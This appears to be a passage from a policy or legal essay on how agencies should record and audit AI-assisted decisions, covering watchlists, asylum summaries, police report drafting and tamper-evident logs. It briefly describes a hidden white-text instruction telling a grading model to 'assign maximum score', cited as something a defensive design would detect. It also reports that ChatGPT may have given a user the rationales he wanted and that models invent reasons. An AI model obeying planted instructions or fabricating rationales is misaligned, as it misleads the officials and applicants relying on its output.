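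The law may still treat the model's explanation as the agency's reason. Although ChatGPT's one-line rationales are poor evidence of why it answered "Yes", they are good evidence of why DOGE cancelled the grants, because DOGE adopted them and Fox defended several under oath. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had given its user the reasons he seemed to want, but she did not have to determine whether it had, because the government was responsible for the reasons either way.

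### A dossier for each system

If neither replay nor the model's explanation can show why the model gave an answer, a court needs something else to review. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, which first appeared in February 2026, rejects requiring agencies to explain each AI-assisted decision in the traditional way, because this would encourage invented reasons and prove only that the agency can write a plausible explanation. The paper makes three proposals instead.

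The first is a *Model and System Dossier*, which would become part of the administrative record whenever an agency relied on an AI system to make rules or decide cases. It would cover:

- the system's purpose, its role in the decision and the discretion left to officials
- the data used for training and in operation, with known gaps
- measured performance, including differences between groups of people
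- attempts to make the system fail, and what the agency did about the weaknesses they exposed
- the plan for monitoring it, and a log of changes
- which explanations it can produce, and their limits
- the responsible officials, and any restrictions imposed by the vendor

Second, when an agency made a *material model change*, it would have to update the dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effects. A material model change is an update that significantly alters outcomes, the factors behind them or the people affected. If the invented agency's model recommended approving 70% of claims before an update and 62% afterwards, the agency would in effect have changed its rules, even without amending a regulation.

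Under the third proposal, *deference to audit*, a court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had completed the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed.

Auditing the model is attractive mainly because one good audit can serve thousands of cases. When a court orders an agency to repair a model, it improves every later decision that uses it, whereas correcting one official's mistake on appeal may not change how she decides the next case. Judges are also better at checking whether an agency followed a testing procedure than at examining a neural network.

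However, the dossier would have done little for the humanities grantees. An agency must write one when it adopts a system, but the NEH never adopted ChatGPT; an official from outside the agency used it. The missing dossier might have been a ground for a legal challenge, but only once the grantees knew a model had been used. Even an excellent dossier on ChatGPT would not have contained Fox's prompt, which caused most of the harm. A general-purpose model performs a different task with each new prompt, so the prompt needs its own testing and approval.

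The presumption is harder to defend than the dossier. A system that is right in 98% of cases can still be wrong about the family in front of the judge, who would have to find a flaw in a long technical file, probably without a lawyer or an expert. The quality of the audits is also uncertain. The paper acknowledges that an agency's own auditors may share its blind spots, and that outside bodies would need more technical staff. Agencies could fill a dossier with copied sentences, as some did in the US AI inventories.

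The paper recommends that agencies use language models to write individual explanations of refusals, which would be far more useful than form letters, but it also lists invented rationales among the ways such systems fail. It suggests checking every citation against the file and testing the stated factors on similar cases, and points out that officials also give reasons that are not their real ones. These checks would help, but it would be safer for the official to record her reasons first and use the model only to put them into plain language.

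The dossier would be a good addition to the system documentation agencies keep now. Courts should use it to judge the system, but they should still require the prompt, the output and the official's reasons before upholding a decision about an individual.

### When the model writes part of the file

Some agencies use a language model to prepare the evidence instead of recommending a result. This is riskier than it seems, because the decision-maker can mistake an error in a summary for something the applicant said.

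The UK Home Office tested a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports an average saving of 23 minutes per case. It also reports that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and that the Home Office removed these from the trial.

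The 9% combines missing references, which make a summary harder to check, with inaccurate statements, which can lead to a wrong refusal. It also includes only the defects that somebody noticed, and omissions are easy to miss. Suppose a woman tells her interviewer that soldiers detained her in March and again in May, but the summary mentions only March. The official then reads a medical report that describes injuries from both detentions, and concludes that her story has changed. Asylum claims often depend on whether the official believes the applicant, so that conclusion could decide the case.

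To make such an error traceable, the Home Office would need to keep the recording, the transcript and the unedited summary, and link each sentence of the summary to the passage it came from. The log should show whether the official opened the transcript before deciding. The applicant's lawyer should also receive the summary, since the applicant is the person most likely to notice what is missing. This checking would use up some of the 23 minutes, and an evaluation of the time saved should account for it.

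Police forces in the United States use similar software to write reports. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells Draft One, which turns a camera's audio into a first draft for the officer to edit. In *Axon’s Draft One Is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that the product did not keep that draft, so nobody could tell which words in a submitted report were the officer's. An Axon manager had explained that storing the draft would create "disclosure headaches" for customers.

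The wording of a police report matters because prosecutors rely on it and officers use it to refresh their memory before testifying. In Heber City, Utah, where police were testing software that drafts reports, one report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. According to the broadcaster FOX 13, the film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Any officer would catch that mistake, but she might not notice if the draft attributed a threat from a television to the suspect.

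California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as the official report. The report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio the AI drew on. A defence lawyer can then compare the recording, the draft and the final report to see which errors the officer corrected and which remained in the version she signed.

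The law provides that the draft is not the officer's own statement. That is fair, since she did not write it, but it limits how a defence lawyer can use the draft to contradict her. The minimum audit trail does not include the prompt, the system instructions or the model version. Without them, an expert could show that a draft was wrong but might struggle to tell whether the same fault affected other reports. Police agencies should require these fields in their contracts, as the software already has the information.

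Even a complete trail cannot show what the officer remembered before she read the draft. The remedy, as for an official who sees a risk score too early, is for her to dictate a short account of her own first, which the software can store with the time. This would take a few minutes, and police may object that they bought the software to save time. But Adams and colleagues tested AI drafting with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found that it did not make officers faster at writing reports (*No Man's Hand*, 2024).

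## Recording why a person is put on a watchlist or risk list

A *watchlist* names people whom an agency wants other officials to question, search or refuse. An error in a police report usually affects one case, but an error on a watchlist can affect someone every time they book a flight, apply for a visa or meet a police officer. The entry lasts until somebody removes it, and other agencies copy it. Because the person may never learn that the entry exists, the agency can't rely on them to correct it and has to find the mistake using its own records.

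### How a name gets onto the American list

The US government created its terrorist watchlist, formally the Terrorist Screening Dataset, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains how a name gets onto it:

1. An intelligence or law enforcement agency nominates a person. Only the FBI can nominate someone for purely domestic terrorism.
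2. If the case involves international terrorism, the National Counterterrorism Center stores the classified reasons in a separate database and passes on the person's identifying details.
3. The Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs, accepts or rejects the nomination.
4. The center sends the entry to the agencies that screen people.

Most entries must meet a standard called *reasonable suspicion*. The nominating agency needs specific facts which, together with rational inferences from them, reasonably support the conclusion that the person is "known or suspected" to be involved in terrorism. This standard is easy to meet, partly because its definition of suspicion includes the word "suspected". According to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, a nominator may list someone who probably does not meet the criteria but might, and may consider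 race or religion as long as it is not the only reason.

The part of the list a person is on determines what happens to them:

| Part of the list | Test | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion, plus a threat of a specified kind, such as an attack on an aircraft | Cannot board a flight to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion, plus criteria the government keeps secret | Extra screening at airports, perhaps an armed marshal on the flight |
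| Expanded Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion | The same |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | Reasonable suspicion | A permanent resident may be refused citizenship or entry |
| Exceptions | A connection with a suspected terrorist, without reasonable suspicion | Loss of fast-track airport screening, closer immigration checks |

The watchlist is unclassified so that thousands of officials can use it, but the reasons for listing someone are mostly in classified files. An airport officer can see that a traveller is on the list but not why, so the officer cannot tell if the reason is weak or out of date. The system therefore relies on the judgment of the people who wrote and approved the nomination.

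### A form filled in backwards

On 2 January 2005, Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect finishing a doctorate at Stanford University, went to San Francisco airport to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was in a wheelchair, recovering from surgery. The airline found her name on the No Fly List and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. An official told her she was now off the list, and she flew the next day. When she tried to return from Malaysia in March to see a seriously ill adviser, she could not board the plane. Fourteen years later, the US government still had not let her back into the country.

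She was on the No Fly List because an FBI agent, Kevin Kelley, had misread a form. A federal appeals court reproduced it in a 2019 opinion, which the U.S. Department of Justice has published. The form named six databases and told the agent to tick those into which the person should *not* go. Kelley ticked the ones he wanted:

| Database | Did Kelley want her on it? | Did he tick it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
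| No Fly List | No | No | Listed |
| Border inspection system | No | No | Listed |
| Selectee List | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Visa and passport lookout system | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Data sent to Canada | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Data sent to Australia | Yes | Yes | Not listed |

All six results were the opposite of what Kelley intended. According to the trial judge's findings in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (Alsup, 2014), he learned of his mistake only when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath in September 2013, almost nine years after he made it.

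Ibrahim had asked the government to review her case in March 2005. A year later, the government replied that it had made any corrections to its records that were warranted, but it did not say whether any were warranted in her case. By then she had sued, and the case went to the appeals court twice over whether a judge could hear it. At the trial in December 2013, the government conceded that she had never been a threat. Her daughter, an American citizen, was due to testify but could not board her flight from Kuala Lumpur because of another government error.

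The appeals court concluded that the government had known all along that Ibrahim did not belong on the No Fly List. Yet nobody told Kelley, the agent who had put her there. If he had filled in other forms the same way, the people he considered dangerous enough for extra screening were missing from the Selectee List, and nobody had a reason to check. A correction should always go to the person who made the entry and to everyone who received it.

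The form was also a poor record because it showed which boxes Kelley had ticked but not what he intended, so a reviewer would have found it complete and consistent. On a better form, he would have marked the lists the person *should* be on and explained why. Before sending the entry, the software could have shown him a sentence such as "You are asking us to stop this person from boarding any flight", which he would have recognised as wrong.

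The State Department revoked Ibrahim's visa without knowing why she was listed. The day after her arrest, an official in the department's visa office had a stack of pending revocations based on entries in the FBI's database, with almost no information about what the people had done. The office decided it did not have time to contact each FBI agent individually to find out, and treated the existence of an investigation as enough to revoke a visa. The department revoked Ibrahim's on 31 January. Another official told the embassy in Kuala Lumpur that the practice was to revoke first and resolve any doubts if the person applied again. Ibrahim applied again in 2009, and a consular officer refused her and wrote "(Terrorist)" next to the legal ground.

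Alsup compared damaging information on the watchlist to a bad credit report that never goes away. He ordered the government to trace Kelley's mistaken entries through all its databases, remove or correct them, and confirm under oath that it had done so. But the appeals court noted in 2019 that nobody outside the government yet knew how Ibrahim had come to the FBI's attention, and that no court had determined whether her religion or ethnicity had played a part.

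### What a list entry should contain

A decision record like Novak's would cover much of what went wrong here, but a list entry also needs fields for the time after the decision and for the people who receive it.

| Field | Contents | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Which list, which test, and how the facts meet it | An agent puts someone on the wrong list |
| Evidence and source | Each fact, its date, how reliable the source is, and anything that points the other way | Later readers treat a rumour as a finding |
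| Origin of the name | A person's report, a search or a model, with the version and score | Nobody can find other people whom the same faulty search picked out |
| Approval | Who nominated the person, who approved it, and what each of them read | Two officials each assume that the other checked |
| Review date | When the entry expires unless someone renews it with reasons | An old suspicion stays on file because nobody looks at it |
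| Recipients | Everyone who received the entry, when, and what they did with it | A removed name survives in other systems |
| Removal | The date, the reason, and each recipient's confirmation | Officials keep acting on a withdrawn entry |

Entries should expire unless a reviewer finds a current reason to keep them. If an entry stays until somebody objects, an overworked reviewer keeps people on the list by doing nothing. With expiry, a dangerous person could drop off the list because an analyst was away, so the software should warn the agency well in advance and allow one short extension.

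Removal is harder than it looks. Suppose a border agency lists a man called Daniel Oster because he has the same phone number as a suspected arms smuggler. Two months later, it discovers that the phone company had reassigned the number, and it removes him on 2 June. The recipients field might then look like this:

| Recipient | What it did with the entry | Position on 15 June |
|---|---|---|
| Airline screening office | Stopped him boarding on 9 April | Name deleted |
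| Visa office | Revoked his visa on 20 April | Name deleted, visa still revoked |
| City police | Added a warning to his car's number plate | Name deleted, warning still in place |
| Partner government | Unknown | No reply |

All three domestic recipients could truthfully report that they had deleted Oster's name. But the visa office and the police had created their own records from the entry, and those remained. If Oster applies for a new visa, the officer will see a revocation and may refuse him because of it. In its removal notice, the agency therefore has to ask each recipient to reconsider whatever it did because of the entry. The agency cannot force a foreign government to comply, but it can record that it does not know what happened to that government's copy, and warn Oster before he travels there.

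Recipients also need to know why an entry was removed, not just that it was, because the reason affects what they should do next. GAO describes three ways in which an entry can become unwarranted: the information turns out to be false, an innocent traveller's details have got into someone else's record, or the person's circumstances change, for example because they break off contact with a suspect. In the first two cases, recipients should undo what they did based on the entry. In the third, their original decision may have been right at the time, and they may only need to stop acting on the entry.

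People who were never on the list need a different correction. If border officers repeatedly mistake a traveller for someone with a similar name, US Customs and Border Protection can create an override record so that officers stop referring her for extra checks. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, has a separate list of cleared travellers, who enter a seven-digit number when they book. This works, but the traveller has to keep using the number for as long as the other person stays on the list, possibly for the rest of her life.

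### What the auditors found

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that examines counterterrorism programmes, published a report on the watchlist in January 2025. It counted more than a million people on the list, about 6,000 of them Americans. According to Just Security, the board found that 40% of people initially flagged as a possible match turn out to be someone else. The board also confirmed that the government prioritises collecting new information over reviewing old information that may no longer be accurate. It recommended regularly reviewing whether entries are current and reliable, and assessing whether adding *mitigating information*, which probably means facts suggesting that a person is not a threat, makes entries more accurate.

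GAO looked at the complaints system. US citizens, nationals and permanent residents made about 20,000 complaints between December 2021 and September 2023, of which only 289 had anything to do with the watchlist. The outcomes were:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| No change | 171 |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 |
| Mistaken for someone on the watchlist | 21 |
| Moved to a less restrictive part | 9 |

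Excluding the 21 people who were never on the list leaves 268, of whom the government removed 88 (33%). The board reported that about a third of 268 Americans who complained in 2022 and 2023 had come off the list. The two bodies were almost certainly counting the same cases, so their figures should not be treated as separate evidence.

A removal rate of one in three is high for a list that the government is supposed to review regularly. It does not show that a third of the 6,000 listed Americans should come off, because people with a good case may be more likely to complain. The 88 entries may also not all have been wrong from the start. But these reviews happened because someone complained. The government already had, or could have obtained, the information that led to removal, and had not acted on it in its periodic reviews. People who do not suspect that they are listed do not complain,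 so they never prompt such a review.

GAO's recommendations suggest which controls were weak. GAO asked the National Counterterrorism Center to develop a process for reviewing its nominations of Americans every year, and the FBI's center to monitor whether its own twice-yearly reviews were on time. The agencies had no overall time limit for answering a watchlist complaint, and their agreement on how to handle complaints dated from 2007. The FBI's center also needed procedures for checking whether a listing was still justified when someone lost a job credential because of it and appealed. Of GAO's 24 recommendations, 23 remained open in August 2025.

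A House bill (text available from Bill Sponsor) would make DHS check that each new nomination is free from error and audit its nominations of Americans every year. These checks would be useful, but they would cover only DHS nominations, and Kelley worked for the FBI. A reviewer would also have to do more than read the form, because only a call to Kelley would have revealed his mistake.

The government also cannot be sure what happens when the list reaches state and local police, its most numerous users. They see an alert when they check the name of a driver who may be on the list. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026) examines how the FBI guides these officers. HSToday's *FBI Should Improve Guidance for State and Local Use of Terrorist Watchlist* (2026) reports that in half of the interviews with police agencies, officials said their officers may not always know how to respond to an alert. An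 entry should therefore include a plain instruction about what the officer may do, so that a driver whom the government merely wants to keep track of is not handcuffed because the alert contained the word "terrorist".

### What is known about AI in nomination and screening

Software compares travellers with the list, and the 40% figure gives some idea of how often its first result is wrong. It is much less clear whether models also propose names for the list. Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024) explains that analysts vet every nomination before the FBI's center reviews it, but that happens after somebody has picked out a person. If a model searched millions of messages or travel records and an analyst nominated one of the people it found, the file could accurately show a human nomination without mentioning the model.

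The public cannot check the current rules for this. The most detailed version available is The Intercept's leaked copy, *March 2013 Watchlisting Guidance* (2013), which the government has since replaced. The White House's requirements for high-impact AI do not cover national security systems, so the federal AI inventories are unlikely to provide this information. Recording the origin of each name would at least let an inspector with access count how many entries began with a model and compare how often those and other entries were later removed.

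More is known about visas, although much of it comes from unnamed officials. In March 2025, Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* reported that the State Department was starting "Catch and Revoke", a programme that included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts for signs of sympathy with Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Officials were also checking lawsuits by Jewish students and news reports of demonstrations. One official said a visa could be revoked over a post that appeared to endorse the attack of 7 October 2023 and looked "pro-Hamas". The programme was separate from the matching of student records with a police database.

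The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) puts the number of visas revoked for all reasons in the first year of the second Trump administration at over 100,000. Thousands of student visas were reportedly among them. The law lets the Secretary of State or a consular officer revoke a visa at any time and at their discretion, and a visa holder already in the country may then be deportable. The government has not published which model it used to review posts, what instructions the model received, how often the model was wrong, or how many revocations began with the model's output.

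Peter Hatch, a senior DHS intelligence official, testified in a 2025 lawsuit about the arrest of student activists that his team had looked into about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website whose anonymous operators profile people they consider hostile to Israel. The team wrote reports on between 100 and 200 people. Recording where each name came from matters as much here as when a model supplies the names, because someone with a grudge can get a person onto a website.

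Social media posts are difficult evidence because a student may quote a slogan to criticise it, share a news photograph without comment, or have the same name as the person who wrote the post. Someone who reads only "supports a terrorist group: 0.91" cannot tell whether any of these happened. The record should contain the original post with its date and surrounding conversation, any translation, the evidence that the account belongs to the visa holder, the model's instructions and output, and the official's own explanation of what the post means. It should also include whether the official can read the post's language.

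The amount of social media material available to agencies is growing. In December 2025, the State Department began requiring applicants for H-1B work visas to make their social media profiles public, and Customs and Border Protection proposed collecting five years of account details from visitors who do not need a visa. Even if a model's error rate stays the same, it will flag more innocent posts as an agency scans more of them.

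### Europe's conditions for screening passengers

EU countries screen air passengers under a 2016 directive on *passenger name records*, the booking data that airlines hold, such as routes, payment details and travelling companions. National units compare these records with police databases and with criteria meant to identify unknown suspects. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the Court of Justice upheld the directive only by interpreting it so narrowly that many countries had to change their practice.

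The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers had rejected the automated match for at least five out of every six people identified. That would be an acceptable result for a filter if reviewers really do reject the wrong matches, and a disaster if they don't. The Court's conditions accordingly concentrate on the review and the evidence of it:

- Units may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel, and may compare it only with databases of people or objects that authorities are looking for.
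- They must fix the criteria in advance, make them specific and non-discriminatory, and include circumstances that count in a passenger's favour as well as against.
- A person must review every match individually, using clear and objective standards, before the unit passes it on.
- Units must document the processing so that a supervisor can check whether it was lawful.
- After six months, they may keep a passenger's data only if there is objective evidence of a connection with terrorism or serious crime.

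The requirement to fix the criteria rules out systems that change their criteria, or the weight they give them, without human intervention. The Court was also concerned that nobody might be able to find out why an opaque AI system had flagged a passenger, who would then be unable to challenge the match effectively. A model that was trained once and then frozen would satisfy the ban on self-modifying systems. But if the unit couldn't say which features of a booking had produced a match, it would struggle to show that its criteria were specific or that a reviewer had tested them.

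Under the judgment, an authority does not have to tell passengers the criteria during the administrative procedure, because smugglers could use them to book in ways that avoid detection. It must still explain enough about how the system works for passengers to decide whether to go to court. If they do, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk. The authority can meet this requirement only if it saved the criteria in force on the day of the flight.

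### Police risk lists

Some police forces have made lists of people they think may commit violence or become victims of it. These lists need less secrecy than terrorism lists, so inspectors have been able to describe their records in more detail.

In Los Angeles, the police ranked "chronic offenders" by points. Under the original scheme, a person got five points for each of four things: a violent crime on their record, an arrest with a handgun, gang membership, and being on parole or probation. Each recent contact with the police that officers considered worth recording added one more. Here is how two invented people would score:

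| | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 5 | 0 |
| Arrest with a handgun | 5 | 0 |
| Gang membership | 0 | 5 |
| Parole or probation | 0 | 5 |
| Recorded police contacts | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 17 |

The second man has no history of violence but ranks higher. Two of his scores depend on what officers wrote about him. The gang label may come from an officer's observation, and he may have seven contacts because he lives on a street that the police patrol heavily. Once he is on the list, officers have a reason to stop him again, and each stop can add a point. None of this is visible in a record that shows only "17". If the record separately identified the stops made because he was on the list, the department could leave them out of the score.

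The Los Angeles Police Commission's inspector general reviewed the programme in *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). Stations had used different criteria to select people, and some had not relied on the points at all. Of the people on the list, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The records were so inconsistent that the inspector general could not work out whether the programme had reduced crime. The department had suspended the list in 2018 and ended the wider programme soon after the review.

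Chicago police used a statistical model to score people on their Strategic Subject List from 0 to 500 for their risk of being involved in a shooting, as either the attacker or the victim. An officer therefore could not tell from the score alone whether a person needed watching or protecting. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions Put into Practice*, studied an early version of the list covering 426 people. Those on the list were no less likely than similar people to be shot, but the police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. The researchers thought officers might have used the list to find suspects after shootings.

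The city's inspector general said in a January 2020 advisory that the police had stopped using their predictive models two months earlier. The inspector general criticised unreliable scores, poor training, weak controls on who could see the results, and the use of arrests that had not led to convictions. Better provenance could have fixed the last problem. If a court clears someone, the arrest should no longer count towards their score, but this is possible only if the model's input is linked to the outcome of the case.

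Chicago's gang records were worse. In April 2019, the same inspector general reported that the police had labelled more than 134,000 people as gang members on arrest records, and had recorded neither a gang nor a reason for over 15,000 of them. Without a recorded reason, even an officer willing to help could not have told those people what evidence would clear them. More than 500 outside agencies, including immigration authorities, had been able to look up the labels. The police did not tell people they had been labelled and offered no way to contest it.

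A risk list is easier to defend when it leads to an offer of help, such as a job programme or a visit from a social worker, because a mistake then does the person little harm. The entry should state which uses the department has approved. Without that limit, a detective can use a list made for social workers as a list of suspects, as may have happened in Chicago.

### When the agency keeps its reasons secret

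US policy is normally neither to confirm nor to deny that someone is on the terrorist watchlist, to protect informants and investigations. If three people met in a kitchen and the government tells one of them that it knows what they discussed, he can work out who the informant is. A suspect who learns that he is listed may destroy evidence or change his phone. The policy has to cover innocent people as well, because a group planning an attack could have each member ask, then send one who is told he is not listed.

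These arguments justify less than agencies claim. Someone who cannot board a plane already knows a good deal about their status. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* notes that DHS began telling Americans whether they were on the No Fly List after a court found that the previous process violated their rights. The oversight board recommended the same for Americans on the Selectee List who complain after repeated extra screening. These travelers might not be certain they are listed, since airports also select people at random. But a real terrorist who gets extra screening on every flight will conclude that they are on the list anyway.

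Secrecy also hides mistakes. In Ibrahim's case, the most important fact was that an agent had ticked the wrong boxes, and revealing it would not have endangered an informant. An agency should therefore have to decide separately whether to classify each field, so that it cannot withhold the date, the criterion or the name of the form just because the source is secret. Several arrangements can replace full disclosure for the fields that remain secret.

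The simplest option is a summary of the reasons. Under the process for Americans on the No Fly List, a person denied boarding can ask for confirmation of their status and, where possible, the reasons. Nine people requested more information in the period GAO studied. The government moved one of them to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open when that period ended. When the TSA refuses a transport worker's credential, it can send a letter summarising the damaging information without confirming that the person is on the watchlist, so agencies can write such summaries when they have to. EU law goes further. In *ZZ* (C-300/11, 2013), the Court of Justice held that a man whom Britain had refused entry on security grounds must at least learn the essence of the grounds against him.

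A summary should be specific enough for the person to recognise a mistake. Before Ibrahim's arrest, Kelley interviewed her and asked about Jemaah Islamiyah, a terrorist organisation. Ibrahim belonged to Jemaah Islah Malaysia, a professional association for people who had studied abroad. Alsup did not find that Kelley had confused the two. But if an agency did make that mistake, a person told only of "links to an extremist organisation" would have to guess which one was meant, whereas the organisation's name would let her quickly explain the error.

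The government could also show the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. The board suggested that the government consider this, and Britain has used such lawyers, called special advocates, since the 1990s. An advocate can challenge a weak source or notice that two reports come from the same informant. However, once British advocates have seen the secret material, they generally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent. An advocate who read "Jemaah Islah" in a file might not know that it was harmless, and could not ask the person about it. Cleared lawyers work best when the person also receives a summary of the evidence and can supply the facts before the advocate sees the file.

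Judges can also read the evidence in private. Alsup reviewed the documents that the government wanted to withhold from Ibrahim. He upheld its claim of state secrets for nearly all the classified documents but rejected most of its other claims, and the unclassified evidence was enough to establish the error. But Ibrahim's lawyers could not respond to what the judge had read, and at one point they asked him to step aside because he had read it. Alsup also asked the press and public to leave the courtroom at least ten times during the trial.

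The government first told Judge Alsup that neither side could rely on evidence it withheld as a state secret. Shortly before the trial, it argued that he should dismiss the case because the secrets were central to it. He refused. If a government can end a case by withholding its reasons, it gains more from secrecy when those reasons are weak. Courts should hold agencies to the first position and bar both sides from relying on withheld evidence. When agencies add someone to a list, they should record which facts they would be willing to defend before a judge.

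The standard may also be secret. The full version of Alsup's ruling came out three months after the trial decision. According to the plaintiff's lawyers, in McManis Faulkner's *Unsealed Decision in Nation's First "No-Fly List" Trial* (2014), it revealed that the government had used a classified exception to the reasonable-suspicion standard, which allowed it to list people who posed no threat. GAO's public description of the watchlist now includes a category of exceptions, though it is unclear whether this is the same one. An agency may need to hide its evidence, but it is hard to see how disclosing that a test exists would help a terrorist.

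Independent inspectors avoid many of these difficulties because they can see whole files and compare thousands of them. They could find, for example, that one office's entries are removed three times as often as another's. But they seldom decide individual cases. Inspectors general in the US can investigate complaints about the watchlist and recommend changes, but may not be able to take anyone off it. Agencies can also restrict what inspectors publish. Just Security reports that agencies stopped the oversight board from disclosing the kind of information it had released before.

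The board normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight. Days after the board published its watchlist report, President Trump removed its Democratic members, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. In April 2026, the board was still publishing staff reports under rules for operating without a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*. One largely praised a surveillance power that allows the government to collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. Civil liberties groups objected that a body designed to have several members of different views now had one. Even if the staff did careful work, the public has less reason to accept conclusions based on evidence it cannot see when no dissenting member could contest them.

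When the reasons for an entry are secret, the record should therefore show who outside the agency has examined the entry and when. If no outsider has examined it since 2016, for example, a judge has good grounds to ask for the file.

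## Preserving the record and using it as evidence

A judge needs to know that a file is the one the agency made at the time. The people with the strongest reason to change a record often work for the organisation that stores it. If Officer 27 heard that Irena Novak had complained, she could add "phoned claimant, no answer" to the record of 4 March. An ordinary database might then show the new text with no trace of the old. Software can't prevent every such change, but it can let an outsider detect one.

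### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Both methods use hashes, short codes that software calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

A *hash chain* ties each log entry to the one before it:

1. The software calculates the hash of entry 1.
2. It adds that hash to entry 2 and calculates a hash of the two together.
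3. It adds the result to entry 3, and continues in the same way.

If Officer 27 changes her entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored with the next entry. To hide the change, she would have to recalculate every later hash. An administrator who controlled the whole log could do that in seconds, so the agency should send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor, every night. If someone rewrote the chain, its final hash would differ from the auditor's copy.

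Chains are slow to check. To confirm the first of a million entries against the latest hash, the auditor has to work through all the others. A *Merkle tree*, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For a log with four entries, A to D:

1. The software calculates a hash of each entry.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and calculates a hash of the pair. It does the same for C and D.
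3. It joins the two results and calculates a final hash, called the *root*, which the agency sends to the auditor.

Suppose Novak has a copy of entry C and wants to know whether it is in the log. The agency sends her the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Her software calculates the hash of C, combines it with the hash of D, and combines the result with the combined hash of A and B. If the final hash matches the auditor's root, the log contains her entry exactly as she has it.

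She needed two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. With a million entries (about 2²⁰), she would need about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The agency could print them in a square barcode on her letter.

The hashes do not contain other people's records, but someone could guess the text of a short entry, calculate its hash and see if it matches. Software should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. This also lets the agency delete the text and random number of an entry it no longer needs but keep the hash, so that everyone else's proofs still work.

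A dishonest agency could keep two versions of the log and give different roots to different people, so agencies should publish the root where everyone can compare it with the one they were given. As the log grows, a similar short proof shows that yesterday's log is still the beginning of today's.

The main benefit for administrative law is that an outsider can check that the reasons had been recorded by a given time. If the auditor received the tree's root on the evening of 4 March, every entry in the tree existed by then. A court that considers only the agency's grounds at the time of the decision can tell them apart from anything Officer 27 wrote after the complaint.

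Neither method can show that an entry is true. If Officer 27 falsely writes on 4 March that she phoned Novak, the log will preserve that false entry unchanged. A log also cannot show what was never recorded in it, such as the questions about humanities grants that Justin Fox typed into ChatGPT rather than an agency system. To find omissions, an auditor needs a count from another source. If the payments office stopped 412 benefits in March and the log has 409 suspensions, three decisions are missing.

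### Proving which model ran

A log can preserve a model's output but can't prove that the approved model produced it. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a way for a funding agency to prove this while keeping its model and scoring criteria secret, so that applicants cannot write proposals to please the model. It uses *remote attestation*, in which a computer's processor provides signed evidence of the software it has loaded. The process would work like this:

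1. The agency publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring criteria and prompt.
2. When a proposal arrives, software calculates a hash of the original file. It then extracts the readable text and calculates a second hash. It also reports suspicious content, such as white text on a white page telling the model to "assign maximum score".
3. The model runs in a sealed part of the processor, whose memory even the computer's operator cannot read. The processor calculates hashes of everything loaded there and signs them with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
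4. An outside checker compares these hashes with the published list. The signed report includes a number the checker has just supplied, so the agency can't reuse an old report.
5. The sealed software signs the model's scores before they leave. The agency stores them with the hashes and a trusted timestamp in a log built on a Merkle tree.

An applicant who appeals could then have an auditor confirm that the approved model scored the file she submitted and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. This would be particularly useful for language models, since replay is a poor check on them.

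Bicakci acknowledges that a biased model with bad criteria would pass every check. The agency might also write the list of approved hashes itself, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to hold it. The proposal is a design, without a trial or any measurement of how much it would slow the model down.

Text extraction needs more attention than the sealed processor. It happens outside the sealed area and keeps only readable text and headings, so the model could receive a proposal without the chart its argument depends on. Comparing the two hashes would not reveal the omission, because they differ for every proposal. The auditor has to repeat the extraction and read the result.

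Secrecy is also easier to defend for grants than for benefits. A funder has some reason to hide what its model rewards, but a family applying for benefits is entitled to know the income limit. Attestation should supplement the explanation of a benefit decision, not replace it.

### How long to keep records

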